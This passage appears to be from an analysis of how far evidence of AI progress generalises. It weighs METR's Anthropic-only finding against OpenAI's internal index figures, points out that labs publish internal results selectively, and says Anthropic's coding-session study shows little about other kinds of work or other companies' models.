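A rise at one company may reflect its own starting point, tools and staff. METR's finding that the pace nearly doubled, for example, concerned only Anthropic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch's figure of 14 since late 2024. That is only 17% faster. The comparison is rough because the two versions may use different benchmarks, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's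 pace has doubled too.

Comparable data from other companies are scarce. Naam notes that Google DeepMind has published a chart much like OpenAI's, but it covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. Companies also choose which internal results to release and when. If each lab tracked ten measures and published only the one that had risen most, the published rises would exaggerate progress even if every number were correct.

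Extending a result to other users of the same tool is a smaller step. In the study of coding sessions, Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. This suggests that Claude's usefulness for coding does not depend on whether the user is a programmer. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of work in those occupations, or about models from other companies.
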